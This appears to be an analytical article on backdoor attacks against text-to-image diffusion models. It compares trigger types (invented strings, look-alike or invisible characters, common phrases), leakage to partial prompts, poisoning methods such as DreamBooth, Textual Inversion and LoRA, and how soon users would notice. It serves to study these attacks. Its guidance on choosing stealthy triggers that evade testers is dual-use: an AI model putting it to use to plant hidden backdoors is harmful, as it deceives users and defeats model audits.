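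An inspector would also need a separate similarity threshold for each model. Unrelated prompts scored 0.19 on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 0.78 on SDXL, and never produced the target on either model. But on Stable Diffusion 1.5, a score of 0.76 came with a false trigger rate of 14.5%.

Paraphrases of the complete scene had similarities to the trigger prompts ranging from 0.65 to 0.94, and all of them activated the backdoor on Stable Diffusion 1.5. Some must therefore have been less similar to the trigger prompts than the average prompt with the action missing, even though prompts of that kind usually did not activate it. The attack had trained the model not to respond to partial descriptions, so similarity alone no longer determined which prompts activated the backdoor.

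### Language drift and the first remedy

Ruiz and colleagues observed a form of this leakage in personalization before anyone used the method for backdoors. They called it language drift, after a problem in language models, which can lose some of their command of language when fine-tuned for a narrow task.

Their remedy was prior preservation, which mixes ordinary pictures into the training. Before training starts, the unaltered model generates up to about 1,000 of these pictures from a prompt such as "a dog". In terms of the derivation, prior preservation pushes ΔW·h("dog") back towards zero while leaving ΔW·h("[V] dog") free to grow.

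Ruiz and colleagues tested this on 15 subjects with Imagen, Google's text-to-image model. They measured how closely generated pictures of random members of a class, such as dogs, resembled the one subject in the training pictures. A high score means that the general word now produces pictures that look like that subject. The score was 0.664 without the safeguard and 0.493 with it.

For comparison, pictures meant to show the subject scored 0.712 without the safeguard, so the general word produced pictures almost as close to the subject as the identifier did. With the safeguard, the general word scored 0.493 and the identifier scored 0.684. This separated the two much more clearly, but made the pictures of the subject slightly less faithful. Ruiz and colleagues do not give the general word's score for the unaltered model, so it is unclear how much drift remained.

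The noun in a DreamBooth caption lets the model use what it has already learned about the class. Ruiz and colleagues found that a wrong noun increases language drift, and a backdoor's false caption contains a wrong noun by design. In a test on five subjects, likeness to the subject was 0.744 with the right noun and 0.454 with a randomly chosen wrong one. With "can" as the noun for a backpack, for example, the model sometimes drew cylindrical backpacks. The researchers gave no figure for the additional drift, but their finding makes it likely that false captions added to the damage that honest training with the same settings would have done to the poisoned DreamBooth models.

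The ordinary pictures have to match what the model already generates. *Generating Synthetic Data via Augmentations for Improved Facial Resemblance* (2025) describes an attempt to replace them with two collections of photographs from Flickr. The results contained visible artefacts because the photographs differed too much from the model's existing representation of the class. Training on them changed that representation instead of preserving it.

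Prior preservation, which also trains the model on its own pictures, does not always help. *An Improved Method for Personalizing Diffusion Models* (2024) reports that it visibly worsened images of ordinary objects on some datasets.

### What ordinary examples leave unprotected

Protecting one word may not protect others, as the invented example with "car" as the trigger shows. If training must leave "truck" unchanged while giving "car" the same push as before, only one weight change works with two-number embeddings, which is to replace the row (2, 1) in the table with (3, −1). The new row's overlap with "car" is still 5, and its overlap with "truck" is now zero. But its overlap with "cars" rises from 4.5 to 5.5, and its overlap with "teaspoon" goes from 0.5 to −3. "Cars" now gets a stronger push than the trigger, and "teaspoon" gets a considerable push in the opposite direction.

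Real embeddings have far more entries, so training has more ways to protect one word without disturbing another. But ordinary examples still directly protect only the words that appear in them. The more closely a word resembles the trigger, the harder it is to protect, because separating the two takes a larger weight change. A trigger such as "cool car" is difficult because it contains the word that needs protection.

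*Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* describes an attack whose training included fragments of the trigger sentence and penalized any difference from how the unaltered model handled them. The penalty reduced how often incomplete triggers produced the target from 77.78% to 3.04% on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and from 80.85% to 5.72% on SDXL. The attack still succeeded every time with the complete trigger.

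A stronger penalty did not reliably remove the remaining false triggers. At the strongest setting, Stable Diffusion 1.5 had a false trigger rate of 0.30% and an attack success rate of 95.86%. On SDXL, the same setting gave a false trigger rate of 10.03% and an attack success rate of 84.74%, both worse for the attacker than at the moderate setting.

The low rates at the moderate setting probably understate the leakage users would see, because the researchers built those test prompts from the same kind of fragments they used in training. The similarity table used new descriptions with parts removed or altered. When just one element was missing, these prompts activated the backdoor 10.6% of the time on average on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 20.3% on SDXL, more than three times the rates for the fragments.

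## Which words can serve as a trigger without arousing suspicion?

Careful training can reduce leakage, but how well a backdoor stays hidden also depends on the words the attacker picks. An ideal trigger would meet four demands:

- The person who is meant to set it off types it.
- It looks ordinary to anyone who reads the prompt.
- It stays out of the prompts that people use to test the model.
- Its separate words still produce their usual pictures.

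A trigger is harder to hide if unsuspecting users are supposed to set off the backdoor. Testers write much the same prompts as users, so a phrase that many users type will also turn up in tests. An ordinary-looking phrase is also made of words that people use in other prompts, and any change in the pictures those prompts produce could expose the backdoor. A meaningless string avoids both problems, but few people would type it by chance, and it is easy to notice in a prompt.

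### Who types the trigger?

Much of the conflict disappears if the attacker types the trigger. Hiding a forbidden function, one of the two aims that Chen and colleagues describe, calls for a rare key such as "pass=9071". They list near-zero accidental activation among the requirements for such an attack. The key can look as odd as the attacker likes, since only the attacker and anyone the attacker shares it with need to read it.

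Attackers who want to spread advertising or propaganda instead need triggers that many people are likely to type. One of Chen and colleagues' examples ties the general idea of sports to a brand's logo, which is useful to the attacker only if many strangers ask for pictures of sports. Naseh, Roh and colleagues (2024), in *Backdooring Bias into Text-to-Image Models*, likewise chose pairs of everyday words, such as "president" and "writing", because people are likely to use them. The attacker in Huang and colleagues' "beautiful car" example also relies on unsuspecting users.

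A trigger can also get into a prompt without the user choosing it. *Rickrolling the Artist* (Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting, 2022) points out that some websites offer to improve prompts by replacing words or adding keywords. A malicious site could insert a character that the user would never type.

Copied prompts could also spread a trigger. *Descriptions of women are longer than that of men* (Asadchy and Schich, 2024) cites research on two image-generation platforms whose users tended to make variants of existing images instead of developing new prompts. If an existing image's prompt contained a trigger, every variant prompt that kept its wording would contain the trigger too.

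### How the kinds of trigger compare

The table judges each kind of trigger for a backdoor that unsuspecting users are meant to set off.

| Kind of trigger | Would users type it? | Does it look ordinary? | Would ordinary tests miss it? | Do its separate words stay normal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented string ("[V]", "sks") | Only if the uploader advertises it | Rarely | Yes | Mostly, as it contains no ordinary word |
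| Look-alike letter (Cyrillic "о") | No, a tool has to insert it | Yes | Yes, for English prompts | Yes |
| Invisible character | No, a tool has to insert it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| One ordinary word ("coffee") | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Adjective and noun ("beautiful car") | Sometimes | Yes | Depends on the phrase | Depends on the training method |
| Longer phrase ("small nice cat") | Rarely | Mostly | Usually | Depends on the training method |
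| Whole sentence ("I like this photo.") | Rarely | As English, but not as a prompt | Usually | Depends on the training method |
| Sentence structure | By chance | Yes | Depends on the structure | Yes, as no particular word is involved |

**Invented strings.** *Dynamic Attention Analysis for Backdoor Detection in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) lists several triggers that put two meaningless letters before a noun. For example, "aj cat" produces a flamingo and "tq dog" a zebra. A reader might mistake the letters for a typo. But because these triggers contain common nouns, ordinary requests for cats and dogs might also change.

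How odd a string looks depends on the prompts around it. *Linguistic Profiling of Deepfakes* (2024) examined prompts that people had written for image models and found that those for personalized models have their own notation. Square brackets are not unusual in prompts. *A Prompt Log Analysis of Text-to-Image Generation Systems* (Xie, Pan and colleagues, 2023) ranked pairs of terms by how strongly they occur together, and "[" and "]" came fourteenth in prompts for Midjourney, a commercial image generator. People who use LoRAs also expect to type strange identifiers. "[V] dog" would therefore stand out in a plain sentence, but perhaps not in a prompt for a downloaded LoRA.

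A trigger can be a letter replaced by a look-alike from another alphabet. The Latin, Cyrillic and Greek versions of "o" look the same on screen, but computers store them under different codes, so the text encoder receives different input. *Dynamic Attention Analysis for Backdoor Detection in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* also lists "õ" and "á" as triggers, but these are easier to see because a careful reader could notice the accents.

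Such letters are rare only in some languages. Spanish speakers regularly type "á", and almost any Russian prompt would contain the Cyrillic "о". This matters little in *DiffusionDB* (Wang, Montoya and colleagues, 2022), a collection of 1.8 million different prompts from Stable Diffusion's public chat server, because 98.3% of them are in English and about 3,000 are in Spanish. But if a model became popular in Russia, its users could very quickly discover a backdoor triggered by the Cyrillic "о".

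*Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests several triggers, including a zero-width space, a character that takes up no room on the screen. People cannot see it, but a simple program can find it immediately by listing the characters in a prompt. The same program would find a Cyrillic letter in an English word, so these triggers are well hidden only from human readers.

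The triggers in *Dynamic Attention Analysis for Backdoor Detection in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* also include two single ordinary words, "coffee" and "latte", used with VillanDiffusion. A trigger like "coffee" looks normal in a prompt, but it loses its usual meaning because every request for coffee sets off the backdoor. VillanDiffusion's target is a fixed image, so the first person to ask for a coffee cup would see that something was wrong.

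A longer trigger phrase is less likely to appear in a prompt by accident. For example, "small nice cat" reads as normal English, but most people would write "nice small cat" instead.

A longer phrase also contains more words that can activate the backdoor without the rest of the phrase. *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models can be Easily Backdoored through Multimodal Data Poisoning* (2023) describes a backdoor meant to stamp a patch on the picture when the prompt contains "I love diffusion". At first, prompts with only some of these words also produced the patch. The researchers then changed the training so that the backdoor responded only to the full phrase at the very start of a prompt, but an unsuspecting user is even less likely to meet that condition.

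Li and colleagues used the sentence "I like this photo." as a trigger. It would look harmless in a conversation but conspicuous in the many real prompts that contain no sentences. *Linguistic Profiling of Deepfakes* reports that many users write phrases separated by commas, starting with words about quality such as "Masterpiece" or "8K" and then listing what they want to see.

The position of a trigger sentence matters too, because Stable Diffusion's tokenizer cuts off a prompt after 75 tokens. Wang and colleagues found a spike in prompt lengths at this limit, which suggests that many users write prompts that exceed it. A trigger at the end of such a prompt would not reach the image generator.

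**Sentence structure.** Some attacks use a particular order of parts of speech as the trigger. One example in *Dynamic Attention Analysis for Backdoor Detection in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* is article, noun, preposition, article, noun, verb, preposition, noun. "The dog in the park waits for food" fits this pattern, as do many sentences that share no words with it. The prompt therefore needs no suspicious word that a reader could notice, and no single word has to change its meaning.

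Small changes to a prompt can break such a trigger. "The old dog in the park waits for food" no longer fits the pattern because it contains an adjective. *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* calls these triggers "highly sensitive to prompt variations". People who write prompts as lists of phrases would rarely produce the pattern, but those who write full sentences might do so unknowingly.

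### Why Huang and colleagues prefer two ordinary words

Huang and colleagues classify triggers by whether each word already has an entry in the tokenizer's vocabulary. They call words with an entry "old" and words without one "new". "[V]" is a single new word, "[V] dog" combines a new word with an old one, and "beautiful car" consists of two old words.

Textual Inversion cannot redefine a single old word, so the shortest trigger made entirely of ordinary language is a phrase of two old words. It contains no odd characters that would reveal it, and its words keep their usual meanings.

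This reasoning applies only to new-token backdoors, as the poor DreamBooth results for "beautiful car" showed. Li and colleagues list two similar phrases, "beautiful cat" and "cool car", for attacks that change weights. These look just as natural in a prompt, but they aren't protected by a separate vocabulary entry.

The ranking is also based only on how the prompt looks and whether its words still work separately. Huang and colleagues did not ask readers which prompts seemed suspicious or measure how often people type "beautiful car". That frequency matters because few users will set off the backdoor if the phrase is rare, while a tester may do so by accident if it is common.

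### How often people type such words

Several studies have counted words in real prompts. Xie and colleagues used three collections: DiffusionDB, a set of Midjourney prompts from June and July 2022, and the smaller Simulacra Aesthetic Captions. They kept duplicate prompts, so their DiffusionDB total is higher than the number of distinct prompts. In *No Longer Trending on Artstation*, McCormack, Llano and colleagues (2024) added a Midjourney collection from late 2023 and counted the artists that users named.

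| Word or phrase | Collection | How often it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| "detailed" | DiffusionDB | 653,587 of 2,208,019 prompts (30%) |
| "portrait" | DiffusionDB | 412,547 of 2,208,019 prompts (19%) |
| "cinematic" | Midjourney, 2022 | 19,782 of 145,074 prompts (14%) |
| "beautiful" | Simulacra Aesthetic Captions | 2,695 of 34,190 prompts (8%) |
| "Greg Rutkowski" | DiffusionDB | 9.58% of prompts that mention a name |
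| "Wes Anderson" | Midjourney, 2023 | 0.51% of prompts that mention a name |

A backdoor triggered by the word "detailed" would be almost impossible to miss in a test with real prompts. Li and colleagues drew 1,000 ordinary prompts from DiffusionDB for each attack they tested. At the rate Xie and colleagues found, about 300 would contain the word.

Two-word phrases are less common than the words they contain, but some still occur very often. McCormack and colleagues found that "highly detailed" was the most frequent phrase in DiffusionDB. Xie and colleagues counted "highly" in 334,410 prompts, so the phrase can occur in at most 15% of the prompts they analyzed.

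The phrases researchers have used as triggers are probably much rarer. McCormack and colleagues do not list "beautiful car", "cool car" or "beautiful cat" among the most frequent phrases, and these studies give no counts for them. "Beautiful" is not among the 20 most frequent terms in DiffusionDB. The twentieth, "intricate", occurs in 276,246 prompts, so at most 12.5% of prompts can contain "beautiful", and only a fraction of those will be about cars.

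That fraction may be small, because people use "beautiful" more with some subjects than with others. Asadchy and Schich found that "beautiful" was strongly associated with DiffusionDB prompts about women, compared with prompts about men. They counted 1,606,013 images of women and 779,200 of men.

Cars seem to be a much less popular subject than women. McCormack and colleagues used software to describe 536,014 pictures that Midjourney users chose to enlarge in 2023. Women appeared in 22.26% of them and men in 16.2%. Flowers came sixth at 5.33%, and neither cars nor cats were in the top six. A trigger such as "beautiful woman" would therefore probably reach many more users than "beautiful car", but also be much more likely to turn up in a test.

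A phrase's popularity can also change quickly. "Highly detailed" ranked first in DiffusionDB, tenth in the Midjourney prompts from 2022, and outside the top ten in those from 2023. "Trending on artstation", which refers to a website where artists show their work, fell from fourth to eighth and then out of the top ten across the same three sets of prompts. McCormack and colleagues explain that early guides to Stable Diffusion recommended such phrases, but later versions no longer needed them.

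The difference between DiffusionDB and Midjourney may partly reflect different users and software, but both phrases also became less common within Midjourney. The evidence on artists' names is less clear. Greg Rutkowski, an illustrator, was the most common name in DiffusionDB but was missing from Midjourney's top ten in both 2022 and 2023, so the platform may explain his absence better than the passing of time. An attacker cannot change the trigger in a file people have already downloaded, and users may stop typing a fashionable phrase after a year or two. The counts are also from 2022 and 2023 and may not describe what people type now.

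### Why a common phrase is also a risk for the attacker

A common trigger affects more users, but it also gives more people a chance to discover the backdoor. Users who see the same unexpected object can compare their prompts, and any of them can remove one word at a time until the object disappears. With a rare trigger, few users see the object, so few can trace it this way.

*FameBias* (2024), which describes an attack on pictures of people in particular professions, avoids trigger words that "appear frequently in text" because they would make the attack less specific and the model less useful. The researchers first used nouns for the person in the picture, then tried objects linked to each profession, such as a stethoscope for a doctor and a wrench for an engineer. These objects are natural in pictures of that profession and rare elsewhere, but their average success rate was only 36%.

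Naseh and colleagues kept common words as triggers. To reduce the risk, they designed their backdoors to respond only when two words occur together, and they chose targets that the prompt leaves open, such as the colour of a president's tie. A user who asked for a president writing a letter would still get one. The researchers also argue that the target should not appear every time, because users are more likely to notice it as the rate approaches 100%.

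Requiring two trigger words together did not fully stop the backdoor from affecting prompts that contained only one of them. Naseh and colleagues tested six backdoors, the first three in the table on Stable Diffusion XL and the others on Stable Diffusion 2. They generated 20 pictures from each of 300 varied prompts. The one-word columns average the results for each word used alone.

| Trigger words and target | One word, original model | One word, poisoned model | Both words, original model | Both words, poisoned model |
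|---|---|---|---|---|
| "president", "writing": bald president with a red tie | 4.4% | 9.8% | 12.0% | 64.6% |
| "Chinese", "eating": old Chinese person | 27.6% | 36.2% | 43.9% | 68.8% |
| "professor", "cinematic": female professor | 15.3% | 48.8% | 8.6% | 68.5% |
| "president", "writing": yellow wall | 19.9% | 21.7% | 13.5% | 50.2% |
| "doctor", "reading": dark-skinned doctor | 13.2% | 32.6% | 18.2% | 80.8% |
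| "Einstein", "writing": Einstein in a top hat | 6.6% | 9.9% | 6.9% | 47.4% |

When the prompt contained only one of the words, the target appeared in 26.5% of pictures on average, compared with 14.5% for the original models. This leakage occurred even though the training had included ordinary examples of each word without the other. The rate more than tripled for a female professor but hardly changed for a yellow wall.

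This kind of leakage is a bigger problem for the attacker when the words are common, because many people will use one without the other. But users may not recognize it. A female professor is a reasonable response to a request for a professor, and the original model already drew an old person in 43.9% of pictures when the prompt contained both "Chinese" and "eating". Any one of these pictures could have come from an unaltered model, so a tester would have to compare rates over many pictures. Even a visible logo may not prove that the model was altered, since, as Chen and colleagues note, an attacker could claim that the model generated it at random.

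## Does a natural-sounding trigger work less often?

In published results, natural-sounding triggers work less reliably than odd ones in one setting but not in others. A phrase such as "beautiful car" is less noticeable in a prompt than "[V] car", but an attacker might expect it to work less reliably because the model has already learned meanings for both of its words.

### Success rates with Textual Inversion and DreamBooth

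Huang and colleagues counted successes for two triggers, "[V] car" and "[V] fridge", each with five targets. They generated 100 images for each trigger-target pair from bare prompts such as "a photo of a [V] car". Success was again judged using CLIP.

| Method and trigger | Backpack | Can | Clock | Bowl | Dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textual Inversion, "[V] car" | 99% | 99% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
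| Textual Inversion, "[V] fridge" | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| DreamBooth, "[V] car" | 85% | 99% | 74% | 44% | 77% |
| DreamBooth, "[V] fridge" | 89% | 100% | 98% | 100% | 100% |

An appendix adds ten more targets, including a candle, a teapot and a toy duck. Over all 30 combinations, Textual Inversion averages 99.3% and DreamBooth 92.0%. Nearly all of DreamBooth's shortfall comes from "[V] car", which averages 85%, while "[V] fridge" averages 99%.

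Huang and colleagues attribute the lower rates to competition between two meanings of the trigger phrase. In ordinary personalization, "[V] dog" only has to capture what distinguishes one dog from other dogs. If the training pictures show a car instead, the phrase has to fit both the car and what the model already associates with "dog", so the model sometimes draws a dog and sometimes the car. Textual Inversion avoids this because it gives the phrase a new embedding with no earlier meaning.

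This doesn't explain why "fridge" should compete so much less than "car". DreamBooth may have left hardly any ordinary fridges to compete with, since these models drew a recognizable fridge for only 6% of plain requests. Three of the ten DreamBooth models drew at most 8% of unrelated objects correctly, and their success rates were 99%, 100% and 100%. A model that has lost the ability to draw most other things may score well because it has little else to draw. But an attack can succeed without such damage. The model that drew a bowl for "[V] fridge" had a 100% success rate and still drew 59% of unrelated objects correctly.

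The 44% for "[V] car" and the bowl is also hard to explain as a simple competition. If the other 56 images were due to the old meaning of "car", the plain word should have produced many cars too, but it produced only one in 100 images. CLIP was given only two labels, car and bowl, so some of the 56 failures may have shown neither.

None of the triggers in these counts was an ordinary phrase. Huang and colleagues show sample pictures for "beautiful car", "beautiful teapot", "small nice cat" and "young people", but give no success rates for them. With Textual Inversion, such phrases probably work as well as "[V] car", because the method stores the whole phrase as one entry and its spelling doesn't affect the later calculations. With DreamBooth, however, both words keep their old embeddings and meanings. The sample pictures for "beautiful car" showed the target only part of the time, but so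 did those for "[V]" and "[V] car".

### When some of the pictures are truthful

Huang and colleagues also varied how many of the six training pictures showed the target, a dog. The others showed what the text described, such as ordinary cars for "[V] car".

| Dog pictures out of six | Textual Inversion, "[V] car" | Textual Inversion, "[V] fridge" | DreamBooth, "[V] car" | DreamBooth, "[V] fridge" |
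|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (17%) | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 (33%) | 1% | 2% | 2% | 1% |
| 3 (50%) | 75% | 49% | 0% | 60% |
| 4 (67%) | 73% | 77% | 3% | 100% |
| 5 (83%) | 98% | 99% | 15% | 100% |
| 6 (100%) | 100% | 100% | 77% | 100% |

A model that reproduced its training pictures in proportion would draw a dog 17% of the time after one dog picture and 33% of the time after two. With that few dog pictures, the real models drew almost no dogs. Truthful pictures match what the model has already learned, so they probably start with an advantage over the false ones.

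The effect was strongest for DreamBooth with "[V] car", where a single truthful picture among the six cut the success rate from 77% to 15%. This matters for stealth because truthful examples also keep an ordinary word producing its usual images. Each figure comes from one training run, so small differences, such as 75% versus 73%, mean little.

### The method that leaks less also succeeds more

Textual Inversion produced the target more often than DreamBooth and interfered less with ordinary prompts, which it left almost unaffected. Stealth and attack success therefore need not conflict, because giving the trigger a separate vocabulary entry helps with both.

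Lin and colleagues found the same order in their own test, in which the backdoor had to replace a dog with a cat. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, GPT-4o detected the target in 88.7% of images from the Textual Inversion backdoor and 51.3% of those from DreamBooth. The Textual Inversion model was also more accurate on clean prompts. They concluded that attackers do better by modifying fewer weights. However, once triggered, the Textual Inversion model kept about 30% of the prompt's other details, while the DreamBooth model kept about 60%.

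They repeated the test on Stable Diffusion 2.0, where DreamBooth's success rate fell to 4.4%. They report a 67.7% success rate for Textual Inversion, with 67.09% of the other details preserved. The same two figures appear in the row for an unrelated attack that stamps a patch on the picture, so one row probably contains a copying error.

A trigger that readers can't see isn't necessarily weaker either. Lin and colleagues ran five object-replacing attacks on version 1.5, and Rickrolling, whose trigger is a look-alike letter, had the highest success rate, 96.8% as measured with GPT-4o. *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models can be Easily Backdoored through Multimodal Data Poisoning*, which introduced the BadT2I attack, allows a rougher comparison between an invisible character and conspicuous strings such as "zshq" and "sks".

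| Target | Invisible character, one backdoor per model | Odd strings, three backdoors in one model |
|---|---|---|
| Patch in the corner | 97.8% | 98.1% |
| Cat instead of a dog | 65.8% | 61.8% |
| Black-and-white style | 75.7% | 72.9% |

The two columns also differ in how the researchers trained the models, so the small gaps between them are weak evidence about the triggers. The target made a much larger difference. The model can add a patch to whatever image the user asked for, but to produce a cat it has to replace the dog the user requested.

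Lin and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they ran BadT2I, with success rates of 99.6% for a patch, 91.3% for a style and 40.3% for a replaced object. They suggest that targets that don't conflict with the prompt are easier to plant. Only the patch results clearly support this in both studies, because two of the three styles in the original tests did no better than the replaced objects.

### Why "cool car" fails in an ordinary poisoned LoRA

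A natural trigger causes problems when one small add-on (a LoRA) has to keep a word's normal meaning and also attach a target to a phrase containing that word. In *When LoRA Betrays*, Lyu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained LoRAs that were meant to draw good cars for "car" but a cat, a dog or a plane for "cool car". Pictures that didn't match their captions made up 30% of the training data.

For each target, the researchers generated 5,000 images from "a photo of a car" and 5,000 from "a photo of a cool car". They used Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model that can interpret images, to check whether each one showed the target. After ordinary training on this mixture, the trigger worked in 5.4% of images on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 4.9% on SDXL.

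Lyu and colleagues blame the closeness of the two phrases, which they call "semantic conflict". The model represents "cool car" and "car" by similar numbers, yet training demands completely different pictures for them. The nearer two inputs are, the steeper a function has to be to tell them apart:

slope needed = difference between the outputs ÷ distance between the inputs

In this example with invented numbers, an output of 0 means an ordinary car and 1 means a cat. An odd string lies 2 units from "car", and "cool car" lies 0.1 units from it. Training cannot make the output change by more than 2 per unit of distance.

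| Trigger | Distance from "car" | Slope needed | Trigger's output if "car" stays at 0 | Output for "car" if the trigger reaches 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd string | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| "cool car" | 0.1 | 10 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The odd string causes no difficulty because the slope it needs is well below the limit. But the outputs for "car" and "cool car" can differ by at most 2 × 0.1 = 0.2, so an attacker can't make "cool car" produce a cat without making "car" produce something very close to one.

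A steep slope would also make the trigger fragile, because other words in a prompt slightly shift the position of "cool car". A shift of 0.05 changes the output by 0.025 on a slope of 0.5, but on a slope of 10 it changes the output by 0.5, which is half the distance between a car and a cat.

### What limits the slope?

Lyu and colleagues compare a LoRA to a low-pass filter, which lets slow changes through and suppresses rapid ones. In their view, a LoRA's thin matrices tend to produce broad, smooth changes rather than a sharp distinction between similar phrases.

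Some of the paper's own results suggest that the number of weights is not the main obstacle. The poisoned LoRA for SDXL had 180 million weights, 12 times as many as the one for Stable Diffusion 1.5, and did no better. EvilEdit, an attack that directly edits selected weights of the base model, changed about 19 million weights and succeeded 98.3% of the time. The LoRA's thin tables of weights are not an obvious obstacle either. They limit how many independent changes it can combine, but larger weights can make any single change steeper.

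The training process may matter more. A correction that moves "cool car" towards a cat moves "car" almost as far, and the next correctly captioned picture moves both back. Only the part of the correction that depends on the difference between the phrases remains. In the simplest case, with one table of weights and two inputs of equal length, training learns that difference at a speed proportional to the square of the distance between them. At one-twentieth of the distance, as in the invented example, it would take about 400 times as many rounds. If training stopped at the usual point, "cool car" would still produce a car. Lyu and colleagues call this opposition between corrections a "gradient conflict".

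Treating a whole phrase as a single point ignores that the denoising network receives a separate embedding for every token. The word "cool" distinguishes the false captions from the plain ones, so training could in principle attach the cat to "cool", which need not be close to "car". The backdoor would then work, though it might also add cats to images for other prompts containing "cool", such as "cool house". The closeness of "cool car" and "car" does not explain why training failed to learn this association.

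The share of false pictures may also have contributed. In tests by Huang and colleagues where two of the six pictures were false, about the same share as in the LoRA study, success was at most 2% with either method, even though the triggers contained "[V]". The comparison is loose because the truthful pictures in those tests had the trigger in their captions, whereas the truthful car pictures in the LoRA study were paired with plain "car". Still, the tests show that an odd trigger can also fail when most of the pictures are truthful. Lyu and colleagues don't report training the same LoRA on the same mixture with an odd string in place of "cool car", which would show how much of the failure is due to closeness.

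### What happens when the trigger is forced

A method designed to separate the trigger from the ordinary word raised success to 99.8% on Stable Diffusion 1.5. This supports the explanation based on closeness, though the method also changed other parts of training. Liu and Zhang later retrained the attack with six different adjectives and confirmed that the LoRAs worked with and without the trigger, but their scanner flagged all of those files.

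When Lyu and colleagues pushed the separation too hard, plain requests for a car began to produce cats. The attack's success had already levelled off, so pushing harder caused this leakage without any further gain. This is the second of the two outcomes in the invented example, where forcing "cool car" all the way to a cat also moves "car" towards a cat. The researchers do not report how often the cats appeared, so it is unclear how quickly a user would have seen one.

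At the chosen setting, the damage to ordinary pictures was small. The next table gives results for Stable Diffusion 1.5. The CLIP score measures how well pictures from plain prompts match their text, and higher is better.

| Model | Attack success rate | CLIP score on plain prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered model | 0% | 33.12 |
| Honest LoRA | 0% | 32.36 |
| Ordinary poisoned LoRA | 5.4% | 32.26 |
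| BadT2I | 75.2% | 28.45 |
| Personalization attack | 82.5% | 27.43 |
| EvilEdit | 98.3% | 28.31 |
| Purpose-built poisoned LoRA | 99.8% | 31.42 |

The ordinary poisoned LoRA was almost as faithful to plain prompts as the unpoisoned one, but almost useless as a backdoor. The three attacks on the base model succeeded far more often and matched plain prompts less well. Higher success did not always mean less stealth, however. EvilEdit succeeded much more often than BadT2I with nearly the same CLIP score, and the purpose-built LoRA beat all three attacks on both measures. How the attacker trains or edits the model therefore matters at least as much as the choice of trigger words.

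The purpose-built method was less reliable for styles. Lyu and colleagues made LoRAs that imitated styles such as pixel art and oil painting, and used the natural-sounding trigger "high-quality". The targets were six kinds of sexual or disturbing imagery. Success rates ranged from 75.1% to 88.1% and averaged 81%. Both the triggers and the targets differed, so the lower rate does not show that "high-quality" is a worse trigger than "cool car".

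Combining several such LoRAs weakened the backdoors further. With four loaded at once, the success rate fell from 99.8% to 91.6% for objects and from 81.4% to 65.5% for styles. People who combine LoRAs may therefore see the target less often than a test of a single LoRA suggests.

### Can success rates from different studies be compared?

The same attack can score very differently across studies. In the table, "original" means the paper that introduced the attack, and the last column assumes that Lyu and colleagues used DreamBooth for their personalization attack.

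| Attack | Original | Lin and colleagues, image classifier | Lin and colleagues, GPT-4o | Lyu and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textual Inversion | 99.3% | 76.3% | 88.7% | not tested |
| DreamBooth | 92.0% | 43.3% | 51.3% | 82.5% |
| BadT2I, replaced object | 69.4% | 24.8% | 40.3% | 75.2% |
| EvilEdit | not included here | 37.1% | 61.1% | 98.3% |

Part of the variation comes from the method used to judge the images. The two columns from Lin and colleagues cover the same attacks in the same set-up, but EvilEdit scores 24 points higher with GPT-4o than with the image classifier. DreamBooth scores higher than EvilEdit with the classifier but lower with GPT-4o. The classifier has to assign each picture to one of its fixed categories, whereas GPT-4o only has to answer whether the picture contains a cat. A picture containing both a dog and a cat could therefore pass with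 GPT-4o and fail with the classifier.

The studies also used different prompts. Huang et al. and Lyu et al. used bare templates of the form "a photo of a …", while Lin et al. used fuller descriptions. Lin et al. suggest that these longer prompts are why another attack, BiBadDiff, did worse in their tests than in its original paper. The longer prompts may have lowered the other success rates too.

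Huang and colleagues compare their own 99.3% with 69.4% for BadT2I, but they don't describe testing BadT2I themselves. The 69.4% is exactly the average of the two object-replacement results in *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models can be Easily Backdoored through Multimodal Data Poisoning*, 65.8% for turning dogs into cats and 73.0% for turning motorbikes into bicycles, so it probably came from that paper, which used an invisible trigger, real captions and a classifier trained for the purpose. A 30-point lead across such different tests is weak evidence. The lead itself seems to be real, though, because Textual Inversion beat BadT2I by about 50 points when Lin and colleagues tested both under the same conditions.

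The drop from 99.3% to 82.5% for the personalization attack is probably misleading too. Lyu and colleagues most likely tested DreamBooth. They do not name the personalization method, but they list 860 million altered weights, the size of the whole denoising network in Stable Diffusion 1.5, and Textual Inversion leaves that network unchanged. If so, it is fairer to compare the 82.5% with DreamBooth's original average of 92.0%, or with the 85% it reached for "[V] car".

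That last pair is the closest to a direct answer for DreamBooth. If Lyu and colleagues also used "cool car" for the rival attacks, as their description of the task implies, the attack with a natural adjective succeeded 82.5% of the time, compared with 85% for the one with "[V]". The targets and judges were different, so the trigger's true effect could be larger than this small gap, in either direction. The difference between 5.4% and 99.8% is much more reliable, because the same judge assessed both LoRAs on the same prompts. None of these studies replaced an odd trigger with a natural one while keeping the method, target and judge the same.

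## How soon would a user notice?

To discover a backdoor, a user has to notice an odd picture, realize that several odd pictures share a cause, and conclude that someone tampered with the model. A user who asks for a car and gets a dog will see the problem at once, but may conclude only that the model is bad at generating cars. A car with a strange surface or a small logo on its door is easier to overlook, because image models often make mistakes of that size.

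### When does the first odd picture appear?

Suppose a user types n prompts and makes one picture from each. A fraction f of the prompts contain the trigger, which works with success rate a. The other prompts show a visible trace of the backdoor at leakage rate l. The chance of at least one odd picture is

chance = 1 − (1 − f·a − (1 − f)·l)^n

The expression in the outer brackets is the chance that a single picture looks normal. Raising it to the power n gives the chance that all n pictures do. The rates in this table are invented.

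| Backdoor | f | a | l | 10 prompts | 100 prompts | 500 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare trigger, no leakage | 0.002 | 0.99 | 0 | 2% | 18% | 63% |
| Rare trigger, some leakage | 0.002 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 11% | 70% | over 99% |
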